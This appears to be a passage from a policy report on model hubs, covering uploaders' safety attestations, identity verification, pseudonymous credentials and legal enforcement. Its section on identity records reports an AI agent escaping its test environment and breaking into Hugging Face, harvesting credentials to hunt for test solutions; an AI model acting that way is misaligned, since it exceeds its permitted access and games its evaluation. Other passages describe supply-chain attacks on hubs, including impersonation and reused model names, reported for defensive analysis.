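A hub can also reduce what an uploader gains by lying. If it refuses every untested model, a false test result is worth as much to the uploader as publication. If it accepts "not tested" as an answer and runs its own test, the uploader gains much less by inventing a result. This is a practical reason to penalise false answers but not blank ones, at least for people who publish derivatives of someone else's model.

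This arithmetic doesn't apply to an uploader who believes their false statement, although the threat of a penalty may persuade them to check it first. It is also a poor guide to someone who publishes a model because they want attacks to happen, since their gain isn't financial and they may willingly accept a fine or a lost account.

### Who pays for a false statement?

If nobody detects a false declaration, the uploader keeps the gain. If someone detects it but cannot trace the uploader, the uploader may lose only a free account. Other people can suffer much larger losses.

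A false declaration can harm downloaders who relied on it. A school might choose a model for its homework helper because the uploader reported a high refusal rate, and then have to replace it after it gave a pupil dangerous instructions. One label can also affect many downloaders. In their licence research, Jewitt and colleagues found all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model with an Apache label, in 1,656 applications on GitHub. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have terms that require derivatives to keep the same conditions. If a rights holder objected, the developers of those applications could face the consequences although none of them chose the label.

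The worst harm from a capable model may fall on people who never downloaded it or read its card, such as patients at a hospital that an attacker shuts down. But a false statement adds to that harm only if it changed someone's decision, such as the hub's decision to publish the model. A criminal looking for a model without safeguards does not rely on a claim that it has them.

Honest uploaders lose money less visibly, because they pay for tests and then compete for attention with people who made up their results. The contractors in CyberSheath's survey budgeted an average of $155,204 a year for compliance, so a defence company that lied about its security could underbid an honest one by a wide margin. The sums on a hub would often be smaller, since a short automated test is cheap. But a realistic cyber evaluation that takes specialists several weeks costs more, and honest developers may stop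 paying for such work if visitors can't tell their results from invented ones.

Honest mistakes also cost money to correct. MeriTalk reported in 2026 on a study of defence contractors. Of those that had undergone a third-party assessment, only 63% said they had passed at the first attempt, although nearly all had hired outside help to prepare. An uploader working alone would have no such help. A hub that treated every wrong answer as a lie would punish many people for misunderstanding the question.

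Signed forms can harm the public if they lead a hub to check models less. Hugging Face has few capability checks to cut back, so the more likely danger is that a hub with a complete set of reassuring forms would never start testing for capability, or that its moderators would give a model the benefit of the doubt because the paperwork was in order.

### False assurance or a useful record?

Critics of unchecked attestations argue that they are worse than nothing because they look like evidence. A visitor who sees "refuses 94% of harmful requests" may trust a made-up number, but would know from a blank field that the uploader had said nothing about safety. Chae and colleagues discuss a related worry called safetywashing, in which an organisation appears safe because it discloses information or satisfies formal measures that do little for safety. The defence scores support the critics. A contracting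 officer who relied on the average self-assessment of those 16 companies would have believed that they met most of the requirements, but the reviewers' average was closer to the bottom of the scale than the top.

A specific statement gives a hub grounds to act if it is false. In the GLM-5.3 case, Hugging Face seems to have had to judge what each model was designed for. If the uploader had signed a statement about the model's safeguards, Hugging Face could have tested that statement and removed the model if the statement was false, without having to decide what the model was for. The signed statement would also have stayed on record.

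LOGZONE's case partly supports this reply. The declared score of 110 gave the government a specific claim to compare with the assessors' score of −170. But the declared score was misleading until assessors examined the company, and only then did it become useful. A hub that stored thousands of statements and tested none of them would have the same problem.

The reply also doesn't cover an uploader who truthfully declares that a model has no safeguards and is meant for offensive security work. The hub has no falsehood to punish in that case, so it needs a separate rule about whether to host such models. Banning them would give other uploaders a reason to be less frank, as the GLM-5.3 removal may have done.

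The critics are right to object when a hub presents unchecked statements as proof of safety, and a badge just for completing the form would be a mistake. The case for keeping a record is still persuasive if the hub labels each claim as the uploader's own and tests some of them. Chae and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which outside audits and verification by the hub back up developers' reports, and the hub can remove or restrict models repeatedly linked to misuse.

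A hub could start by testing a random sample of signed statements about capable models and publishing how many failed, much as the cancelled American plan would have done for software. The sample has to be random because complaints mostly concern models that have already attracted attention. If 30 of 200 tested statements failed, the hub would know that roughly 15% of its statements were unreliable, give or take five percentage points, and could say so on every page that displayed one.

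## What does verifying an uploader's identity add?

A hub that catches a false statement can close the account behind it, but if accounts are free, the same person can return within minutes under a new name. Identity verification can help the hub recognise banned uploaders and keep them out. It can also give the hub uploaders' legal names, which the hub can then give to a court. The hub doesn't need legal names to enforce a ban, because it can recognise a returning person without learning who they are.

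### Why bans fail when names are free

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) used game theory to analyze communities whose members can change names freely. They had auction sites, game servers and health support groups in mind, so their result is indirect evidence about model hubs.

In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets any points. Everyone can see the full history attached to a name, but not who is using it. After each round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

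Permanent names make cooperation easy to sustain. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who behaved well in the previous round, and they cheat anyone who did not. Cheating gains a player one point now but loses them two in the next round, so it brings no net gain on average to anyone with at least an even chance of playing the next round. If players can freely take new names, however, a cheater can keep the extra point and return as a newcomer, whom everyone treats well.

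The community can respond by treating newcomers badly, which Friedman and Resnick call making them pay their dues. Newcomers have to cooperate while established players sometimes cheat them. A new name then has a cost, even though nobody charges for it. In a large community where players rarely make mistakes, the share of rounds in which established players must collect dues is

1 / ((1 − a) × (2 − a))

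where *a* is the share of players who leave after each round. If a tenth leave, the answer is about 58%. The dues reduce the community's total payoff by about 5% compared with full cooperation. Honest newcomers bear most of that loss, though those who stay can recover some of it by collecting dues from others.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. For example, everyone could agree to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. That would deter cheating in theory, but in a large group somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so cooperation would collapse.

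A hub could make new accounts wait before they publish a capable model, or rank their models lower in search results. A student with a good first model would then face the same delay or lower ranking as a banned uploader who had just returned under a new account.

An entry fee can also exclude poor users without deterring wealthy ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, wealthy players mind a payment only a hundredth as much as poor players do. If a tenth of players leave each round, a fee would have to exceed 100 points to deter wealthy players from cheating, but a poor player can expect to earn only about 10 points in total. A hub's fee could likewise exclude students and still be trivial to a well-funded criminal group.

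The model also assumes that players want to keep playing. Someone who plans to publish a single dangerous AI model and leave has no reason to protect their standing on the hub. Even a permanent name would not deter that person unless somebody outside the hub could punish them, and a court would probably need their legal name to do that.

### One person, many accounts

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur studied a related problem in networks of computers that share work. He proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can pose as several, except under unrealistic conditions. A hub can act as that authority, so his proof doesn't rule out limiting each person to one account. But it explains why some easier substitutes for an identity check fail.

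One substitute for identity verification is to make every new account solve a computing puzzle. Douceur showed that a participant with 50 times the minimum computing power can pass as 50 participants. If the puzzles are set at different times, the same computer can solve them one after another, so there is no limit on how many identities it can create. People join a hub at different times, and anyone who can fine-tune a capable model probably has plenty of computing power.

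Another substitute is to let established users vouch for new ones. If a hub required five established users to vouch for each new one, five accomplices, or one person with five established accounts, could vouch for any number of fake accounts.

The fake OpenAI privacy tool shows how easily someone can use accounts to fake approval on a real hub. HiddenLayer, a security company, examined the 667 accounts that had liked the upload (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). The names of 657 followed one of two automatic patterns, one of which was a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer concluded that someone had almost certainly inflated the figures to make the upload look legitimate.

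If Hugging Face closed the account that published the GLM-5.3 derivatives, its owner could register a new email address, open another account and upload the files again. The hub might recognise identical files by their hashes, but a small change to the weights would change the hashes. The owner would lose the old account's followers, but anyone searching for an unrestricted model could still find the new upload.

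Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that this kind of failure usually results from disposable identities rather than anonymity itself. They propose giving each person one lasting pseudonym at in-person gatherings. Ford repeated the general point in the title of a blog post, *Let's verify real people, not real names* (2015). Gatherings would be impractical for a hub with users worldwide, but the distinction between a lasting identity and a legal name applies to uploaders too.

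Someone still has to check that each person gets only one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate the problem of one person holding several identities. In practice, the authority has to check people manually or in person, which can be slow and expensive. It must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

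### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

The table describes how each check typically works. Details vary, and a hub could choose to keep more or less than the table suggests.

| Check | What the uploader reveals | What the hub keeps | What a court could recover | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Control of an address | The address and perhaps connection logs | The email provider's records, which may contain no real name | A new free address |
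| Payment card | Card details and billing name | Usually a payment firm's reference and part of the card number | The cardholder's name, from the bank | A prepaid, borrowed or stolen card |
| Organisation badge | Control of a company's web address, or company papers | The organisation's name and a contact | The organisation, and perhaps the person who managed the account | A front company; a hijacked staff account |
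| Government document with face match | Legal name, date of birth, document number and face | Anything from a pass result to full copies | Legal name and perhaps an address | Borrowed or forged papers; an account sold after the check |

An email check shows that someone can read messages sent to an address, but it cannot test whether the account holder is eligible under Hugging Face's terms. ConductAtlas (2026) quotes a clause requiring the holder to be a natural person aged at least 13 or a registered legal entity.

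A card check makes it harder to return after a ban, because the hub can refuse a card it has seen before. But the cardholder may not be the uploader, so the name a court obtains could belong to a parent, an employer or someone whose card was stolen.

Organisation badges take several forms. An organisation earns GitHub's by showing that it owns a web domain, according to GitHub's *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*. The badge is useful if visitors already know the organisation's real web address, but much less useful for a new company, since anyone can buy a domain for a few dollars.

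Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* define an organisation as a workspace that represents a legal entity, several users or both, so an ordinary organisation isn't necessarily a company. Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* describes a simple form for creating one and an optional setting that lets people join if their email address matches the organisation's domain. A badge for the organisation therefore doesn't show which member uploaded a model. To identify the uploader, the hub or the organisation has to keep records of individual members.

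A front company can pass an accurate check of the organisation, so a hub that relied on company documents would also need something like the rule on owners in the 2024 cloud proposal.

Evaluation Cards, a site on Hugging Face that collects test results, already has a badge that connects an organisation to a claim about a model. The site explains in *Get a verified checkmark* that results earn a checkmark if they come from an account associated with the developer's or evaluator's organisation. The checkmark shows that the results came from that organisation, but not that anyone has repeated the test. An attestation from a verified organisation is similar, and has the same weakness if nobody checks the claims.

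The strongest of the four checks uses a passport or another government document. The uploader photographs it, and software checks it for signs of forgery or reads its chip if it has one. The uploader then takes a photo or short video of their face. The software compares the face with the document's photo and checks for signs that the camera was shown a picture, a mask or a generated video.

Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2008) observe in *SybilGuard* that asking for government-issued numbers makes it much harder to create multiple identities. It is still possible, since an uploader could pay someone else to pass the check and then use that person's account. A court order would then produce the name of the person who was paid, who might know very little about the real uploader.

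A successful document check also doesn't show whether the same person already has an account. To find out, the hub has to keep something from each check to compare with later ones, such as a scrambled version of the document number. Someone with two passports could still register twice. Comparing faces across all accounts would catch more repeat registrations, but the hub would need a database of faces, which few pseudonymous contributors would want it to have.

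All four checks become less reliable after the day they are done, because someone else may take over the account. In their study of five hubs, Siddiq and colleagues list hijacked accounts as a threat and warn that people may trust a malicious upload because of the account's reputation and verified badge. After a hijacking, the hub would have the victim's legal name on file as the uploader, so investigators should treat a verified name as a lead rather than proof.

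### Impersonation on model hubs

Identity checks address impersonation more directly than they address dangerous models. Someone who downloads a model because it falsely appears to come from Meta has been misled about who uploaded it, which is what the hub would check. The evidence here comes from model hubs.

*Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, by the security company Protect AI, describes fake organisations on Hugging Face that posed as Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe. Protect AI came across them while scanning more than 500,000 models. Several of the organisations hosted malicious code. One model, presented as coming from the retail group Alshaya, was built to send private settings from the user's computer, possibly including access keys, to an outside server.

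Hugging Face already had a verification process for organisations, but Protect AI found that visitors could easily overlook a missing verification badge. People who downloaded models through a program couldn't see whether the organisation was verified. The hub should therefore also send the organisation's verification status to their software, so that it can block downloads from unverified organisations.

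An impostor can also target a company's own staff. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), by the security researcher 5stars217, describes how any Hugging Face user could create an organisation under any unclaimed name and invite a company's employees to join. The invitations came from Hugging Face, which made them look genuine. If staff joined and uploaded their work, the impostor could read and change it. 5stars217 called this the most effective method they had found for getting malicious models in front of people.

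Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after someone deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register its name and recreate a model at the same address. Programs that fetched the model by name would then download the impostor's version.

The team tested this on models that Google and Microsoft still offered through their cloud services after the models' authors had gone. In each case they registered the abandoned name, uploaded a model with hidden code, and gained access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of software projects on GitHub that relied on names open to the same attack. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared.

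A passport check would not have prevented most of these impersonations. Someone could show their own passport and then call their account "facebook-llama", the name of one of the fakes Protect AI found. To prevent this, the hub has to check whether the person is authorized to use the company's name. It could also stop reissuing deleted names, which would take almost no effort and require no personal data.

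Knowing who an uploader is would help more with repeat offenders. HiddenLayer used code to link the fake OpenAI tool to another account, which had uploaded six repositories about two weeks earlier. The code in those repositories was nearly identical to the tool's and fetched its instructions from the same web address. Some of the suspected fake accounts also followed this account. If one person ran both accounts, a hub that limited each verified person to one account could have blocked one of them, unless the person had borrowed another identity.

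Verifying an uploader's name usually doesn't address the problem with a dangerous model. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 under its own name, so no identity check was needed to establish who had made it. The person who published the derivatives doesn't seem to have impersonated anyone either.

### Checks that hide the name

In the simplest design, the uploader gives their documents to an outside agent instead of the hub. The agent checks them, makes sure the person has no existing identity on that hub, and issues a random number. The hub stores the number with the account and never sees the uploader's name. If the hub bans the account, it blocks the number, and the agent refuses to issue another to the same person.

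In an arrangement called identity escrow, the agent keeps the link between number and name and reveals it only on grounds set out in advance, such as a court order about a signed statement that proved false. The uploader has to trust the agent to keep the link secret, resist requests that don't meet the grounds, and protect its computers. Splitting the link between two agents, so that neither can read it alone, would reduce the damage if one of them were careless or dishonest. Because the agent's promise can't override the law, a court with power over the agent might still order it to reveal the link for some other reason.

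Friedman and Resnick describe a design that removes the link altogether. They call its identifiers "once-in-a-lifetime" because each person can get only one for a given community. The design relies on a blind signature, which lets an agent sign something without seeing it. They compare this to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, which transfers the signature to the letter inside.

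For a model hub, the protocol would work like this:

1. The uploader creates a new pair of keys. The public key will be their identity on the hub, and they keep the private key secret.
2. They disguise the public key by multiplying it by a random factor. They send the result to the agent in a request signed with a key tied to their real identity.
3. The agent checks who sent the request and whether that person already has an identifier for this hub. If not, it signs the disguised key and records that the person has had their turn.
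4. The uploader removes the random factor, which leaves the agent's valid signature on the real public key.
5. The uploader shows the hub the public key and the signature, then uses the private key to sign uploads and statements.

In the common RSA version of this disguise, the agent publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number, when all arithmetic uses remainders after division by *n*. The uploader sends *m* × *r*^*e*, where *m* represents the new public key and *r* is the random factor. The agent raises this to the power *d* and returns *m*^*d* × *r*. The uploader divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, which is the agent's ordinary signature on *m*. The agent has never seen *m*, so it can't recognise it later.

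The uploader no longer has to trust the agent to keep the link between uploader and identifier secret, but the hub must still trust the agent to issue only one identifier to each person. The agent could also guess the link from timing if an uploader collected an identifier and used it a minute later. Friedman and Resnick advise people to wait a random period before using their identifiers.

This design suits a hub that mainly wants its bans to last. It can't help a court identify a defendant, because the agent knows that a person has an identifier but not which one. It also makes mistakes hard to correct. An uploader who loses the private key can't simply get a replacement, since the agent doesn't know which old identifier to cancel and might be giving the person a second identity. Anyone wrongly banned would be shut out permanently, so the hub would need a serious appeals process.

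A single identifier could also cover several sites. Friedman and Resnick suggest that several support groups could count as one community, so that a person excluded from one could be excluded from the others. If model hubs did the same, a banned uploader couldn't just move to a rival hub in the group. But one hub's bad decision would then affect the uploader at every hub in the group, and the hubs could link a person's activity across all their sites.

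Zero-knowledge proofs are more flexible. A trusted issuer, such as a government, checks a person's identity once and gives them a signed digital credential containing a secret number. The person computes a tag from that secret and the hub's name, and proves to the hub that the tag came from a valid credential without showing the credential. A person always has the same tag on a given hub, so a ban lasts, but their tags on different hubs look unrelated.

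The design can also include an escrow. The uploader encrypts their legal name so that only a chosen authority can read it, gives the encrypted name to the hub, and proves that it matches the credential. Everyone has to trust the issuer to give each person only one secret, and the uploader has to trust the authority that can decrypt the name. Of all these designs, this one comes closest to letting a court identify a defendant while giving pseudonymous contributors privacy from the hub.

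Most of the technology exists. Apple devices already use blind signatures to show websites that a visitor is probably not a bot, and in 2025 Google released code for zero-knowledge proofs about digital identity documents. But there seems to be no widely available issuer that guarantees one credential per person, and no large model hub that accepts such a credential.

### Pseudonyms in the EU's digital identity wallet

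The European Union may soon supply part of this. Its 2024 digital identity regulation requires every member state to offer citizens and residents a digital identity wallet by late December 2026. The wallet is an app that holds official proof of identity, and it must also be able to create pseudonyms and store them encrypted on the user's device.

The technical rules base these pseudonyms on passkeys, which many websites use instead of passwords. When someone first registers with a hub, the wallet creates a key pair for that hub alone. The hub stores the public key and, at each later visit, sends a random challenge that the wallet signs with the private key. The hub can tell that the same key was used, but it doesn't learn a name, and another hub would see a different key.

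One person can create several basic passkeys, so a banned uploader could return with a new one. To prevent this, the hub would have to combine the passkey with some proof of uniqueness from the wallet. A court can also recover little from a pseudonym that exists only on the user's device, unless the hub has asked for a name.

Under the regulation, a service that accepts the wallet also can't refuse a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires it to identify the user. A hub that chose to require identification might therefore still have to accept pseudonyms from wallet users, but it wouldn't have to if the law required it to identify uploaders. Uploaders in Brazil or India would need some other credential in either case.

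### Chinese hubs and real-name rules

China's Cybersecurity Law has required many online services to identify their users since 2017. A company that lets users publish information must obtain their real identity and refuse to serve anyone who won't provide it. Users can generally still use a nickname in public. Services often meet the requirement by checking a mobile number, because Chinese phone companies register numbers against identity documents.

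The law's wording seems broad enough to cover sites where people publish and describe models. Siddiq and colleagues found that any user can upload to ModelScope or OpenCSG, two hubs run by Chinese companies, but users may first need a traceable phone number. Their comparison contains no sign of a separate identity check for people who upload capable models.

If the hubs apply the law fully, their uploaders are pseudonymous to the public but not to the authorities. This resembles requiring a statement from a verified person, except that the uploader makes no statement. It is also weaker than a passport check at upload, since people can borrow or buy a registered phone number.

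New rules took effect in July 2025 for a voluntary national service that goes further in hiding names from companies. A person who proves their identity to the government can get a "network number" and use it to register with websites, which don't need to collect the person's identity documents. The service works much like identity escrow with the state as the agent, so it offers little protection to contributors who mainly fear the state.

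Nobody appears to have measured whether real-name rules make uploads to Chinese hubs safer. Original models such as GLM-5.3 come mostly from companies that want the credit, so the rules may not make much difference to them. Any effect is more likely among derivatives, whose makers have more reason to hide their identities.

### Identity records as a target

A hub that collects identity records also has to protect them. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI had been testing the agent's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The agent escaped from its test environment and apparently searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's solutions.

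The agent got in through the software that processes datasets. It used a specially prepared dataset to read secrets from one of Hugging Face's machines, then ran its own code there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agent then collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July.

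On 16 July Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services, and said it was still checking whether customers were affected. According to the later timeline, the customer content accessed was limited to five datasets, all apparently connected with the cybersecurity test. The only customer records the agent read were technical data about searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, and it did not list identity documents or account holders' names among the data affected.

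Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its database on the machines it examined, but cautions that a lack of evidence in the available logs doesn't prove that nothing else was extracted.

The breach is therefore evidence about how well a hub can protect records, not a case of leaked identities. Hugging Face doesn't collect identity documents from ordinary uploaders, so there were few to steal. The agent was also looking for test answers. An intruder with similar access who wanted the legal name behind a pseudonym might have found it if the hub had kept such records on the same systems.

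Someone with a stolen access token might be able to upload a model from a verified person's account. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that in 2024 Hugging Face suspected someone had accessed secrets stored in Spaces, its service for running AI applications. It cancelled some access tokens then, and after another breach in 2026 it advised users to replace theirs.

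Moving the documents to an outside firm changes who has to protect them but doesn't remove the risk of a leak. Discord, a chat service, disclosed in October 2025 that attackers had compromised one of its customer-support contractors and may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Users had submitted many of these photos to appeal decisions about their age. A firm that verifies people for many websites would be an even more attractive target.

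A hub can reduce the damage from a breach by storing less data. For most purposes it needs only the result of the check, the date, a reference that the outside firm can trace in response to a proper legal request, and a code for spotting repeat registrations. It should compute that code from the document number using a secret key stored elsewhere. An ordinary hash would be easy to reverse, since a thief could run every possible passport number through the same function and look for a match.

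Checking fewer people would help even more. A leak of a few thousand names would be serious for uploaders of capable models, some of whom may have good reasons to use a pseudonym. But a hub that verified all 18 million of its users would also put everyone else at risk, including people who have never published a model.

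## Who could enforce these duties, and against whom?

Suppose an uploader signs a statement that a model refuses 940 of 1,000 harmful requests, when it refuses about 200. To penalize the uploader, someone has to notice that the figure is false, find out who signed the statement, decide which sanctions the rules allow, and impose one. If the model is dangerous, someone also has to deal with the copies that people have already downloaded.

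| Step | Who can act | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the false statement | The hub, downloaders, researchers, rival developers, journalists | Nobody reruns the test |
| Trace the author | The hub, or a court that orders it to hand over records | The records hold only a free email address |
| Decide | The hub under its own rules; a court or regulator under the law | The rule is vague, or no law covers the uploader |
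| Impose a sanction | The hub, by removal or suspension; a court, by damages or a fine | The uploader opens a new account, lives abroad or has no money |
| Limit the copies | Hubs, search engines, cloud companies | Copies sit on private machines and file-sharing networks |

A hub can act at every step, and it can close an account without a court order or the uploader's legal name. Governments and courts can impose heavier penalties, but usually only on someone they can name, and they would probably need the hub's records to identify that person.

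### How hubs apply their existing rules

A hub has four main sanctions. It can refuse to publish a model, the only sanction that prevents copies from spreading. It can leave the model online with a label, such as a notice that the model failed a test of its claimed refusal rate. A label would suit an honest mistake. The hub can also remove the model, which stops new downloads from that page, or suspend the account, in which case an established uploader loses their followers and other models.

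Hugging Face can already remove models and suspend accounts. The best recent evidence on how it uses these powers concerns sexual images rather than safety statements. Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent, and any sexual content involving minors. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, compares that policy with practice. The report covers Spaces, which let visitors run a model in a web browser, so its figures don't measure how Hugging Face treats uploaded weights.

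In June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% contained any check on the output, and none checked the user's request or photo, though the language model may have misread some of the code. They then gave each of the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces a single plain request to make the woman in an AI-generated picture topless, and seven did.

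They also ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week, which returned only error messages and did not advertise sexual uses. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

Hugging Face had a clear rule, but many of its most popular Spaces had nothing in their code to enforce it. Spaces should be easier to police than downloaded weights, because they run on Hugging Face's own service. If Hugging Face's policy also required uploaders to tell the truth about their tests, without assigning anyone to check, that rule would probably work no better.

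Two days after the report came out, Senator Margaret Hassan, the ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), asked Hugging Face how many such tools it had identified and how many it had removed. She noted in her letter that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers used, and had said it was technically unable to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. A small non-profit used a language model to screen the code of nearly 500 popular Spaces, so a hub could start there, even if the company is right that it cannot cover all 1.5 million.

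Outsiders noticed the problem in this case, as they did when the news site Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of models for making sexual images of real people. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of them but not all. The company had the exact addresses, so it didn't need to notice or trace the models itself. Either it disagreed about some of them or it didn't finish removing them.

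Some of these decisions are hard. Bouchaud and Faddoul point out in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a follow-up note from AI Forensics, that a model's ability to make explicit images proves little, because people also make them with consent. A detector has to check whether the person in the original photo is still recognisable in the output. A false refusal rate should be easier to judge, because the hub only has to rerun the test.

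Whether a hub enforces these duties depends partly on its commercial incentives. Checking complaints takes staff time, and a strict hub may lose uploaders and their audiences to a rival. Bad publicity, nervous business customers and companies the hub depends on can push it towards enforcement. Payment processors, for example, pushed Civitai into banning models of real people. But they have long experience of refusing sexual content, and it is hard to imagine them investigating an evaluation of a model's cyber capabilities.

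Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could make the platform more or less willing to enforce these duties. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open-weight models, so it gains when such models circulate freely. But it is also much bigger than Hugging Face and has more to lose from a scandal and from regulators.

Legal liability would give a hub a stronger reason to act. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that learns of illegal content and leaves it online can become liable for it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened an investigation under that law in January into the social network X over sexual images made with its Grok tool. But an inflated refusal rate on a model card isn't obviously illegal content, so the liability rule would put little pressure on a hub unless another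 law made the false statement illegal.

A new European ban will test how far such pressure reaches. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports a concern that a ban aimed at apps will miss the tools on Hugging Face that do the same thing. The ban is three days old, so it is too early to know whether it will.

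### Licences and private lawsuits

The company that trained a base model could also enforce duties through its licence, which could forbid people to remove safeguards or require anyone who publishes a derivative to describe its tests accurately. If a derivative broke these terms, the company could sue the uploader or ask a hub to take the model down.

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache are almost useless for enforcing these duties, since they let people alter a model for any purpose. Developers could complain about the many uploads that omit the licence text or copyright notice, but not on safety grounds.

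Stricter licences may be hard to enforce. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, because a training program produces them and no human writes them. If it doesn't, a licence may bind only the people who agreed to it. In the earlier example, Marta may have accepted the company's terms when she downloaded its model, but Jun got his copy from her and may not have agreed to any terms.

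Developers can use the takedown procedure in American copyright law, which hosts usually follow because doing so protects them from liability. Meta used it in March 2023, after someone leaked the weights of its first LLaMA model. GitHub took down a program for downloading the weights, but they were already circulating by torrent.

Under this procedure, an uploader who disputes a takedown must give a name, address and telephone number, state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and accept the authority of a US court. Uploaders who don't dispute a takedown can stay pseudonymous. The same approach would suit attestations. A hub could remove a model if a test indicates that its safety statement is false, and ask for a legal identity only from uploaders who appeal.

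In practice a developer has few reasons to pursue a hobbyist. The developer released the weights so that people would build on them, and a lawsuit would be expensive and unpopular. It might act against a derivative that damaged its reputation, but most developers probably won't monitor thousands of derivatives for false refusal rates.

Someone who relied on a false statement could sue the uploader for misrepresentation. The school that chose a model for its homework helper would generally have to prove that the statement was false, and that the school reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. To prove fraud, the school would also have to show that the uploader knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. A signed, precise statement makes most of this easier to prove. Many licences disclaim all warranties, which helps an uploader who made a mistake but is a much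 weaker defence to deliberate fraud.

Patients harmed when an attacker uses the model against a hospital are in a worse position, because they never read the statement and so can't have relied on it. They would need another claim, such as negligence, and would have to show that the uploader's conduct contributed to a stranger's attack.

American plaintiffs can sue defendants they can't name and ask the court to order a website to disclose any identifying information it has. Because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, courts usually want some evidence of a valid claim before they unmask a speaker. If the hub has only a disposable email address, the plaintiff may pay for this process and still not learn who the uploader is. Even an identified uploader may have no money to pay damages. Given the expense and these risks, a sensible lawyer would advise against suing over a loss of a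 few thousand dollars.

### Laws on false safety statements

Several new laws forbid AI developers to mislead people about safety, but legislators wrote them with large companies in mind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, succeeded the vetoed SB 1047 and became law in September 2025. It forbids developers of the largest models to make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has used nearly the same words since the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote it. The governor signed that act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's briefing.

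*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently answers its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A false claim on a model card is not an answer to a request, but the Commission could ask for the evidence behind the claim and fine a provider that then misled it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 101 |
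|---|---|---|---|
| Who must not mislead | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models |
| About what | Catastrophic risk and its management; for large developers, also compliance with their own safety framework | The same | Information the Commission requests |
| Who can face a fine | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Any such provider |
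| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| When fines start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Fines so far | None known | Not yet possible | None known |

An ordinary person who uploads a derivative falls outside both state laws. SB 53 applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. That total includes later fine-tuning, but only training the person does themselves counts. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so someone who fine-tunes a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens uses about 6 × 10^20 operations, or 1/170,000 of the threshold. Quantising a model, or re-uploading it unchanged,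 normally involves no training.

The New York law defines "person" to include individuals and any "group of persons acting in concert". A loose group of pseudonymous contributors could therefore count as a developer, but only if it had an enormous amount of computing power.

European law is slightly more open-ended. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* defines a provider to include natural persons and those who offer models free of charge, so a hobbyist could in theory qualify. But the Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few derivatives come close to that threshold. The Act separately allows fines for misleading national authorities, but these too concern answers to official requests. The maximum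 is €7.5 million or 1% of a company's turnover, according to *Chapter XII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the penalty rules.

A company that trains a very large model may still escape a fine under American state law. SB 53 bans false statements by every developer above the computing threshold, but its penalty clause covers only those with revenue above $500 million. Zhipu AI's 2025 revenue was almost certainly far below that. If so, the company could have lied about GLM-5.3's catastrophic risks in 2026 without facing a penalty under SB 53. Collecting a penalty from a company in China would also be difficult.

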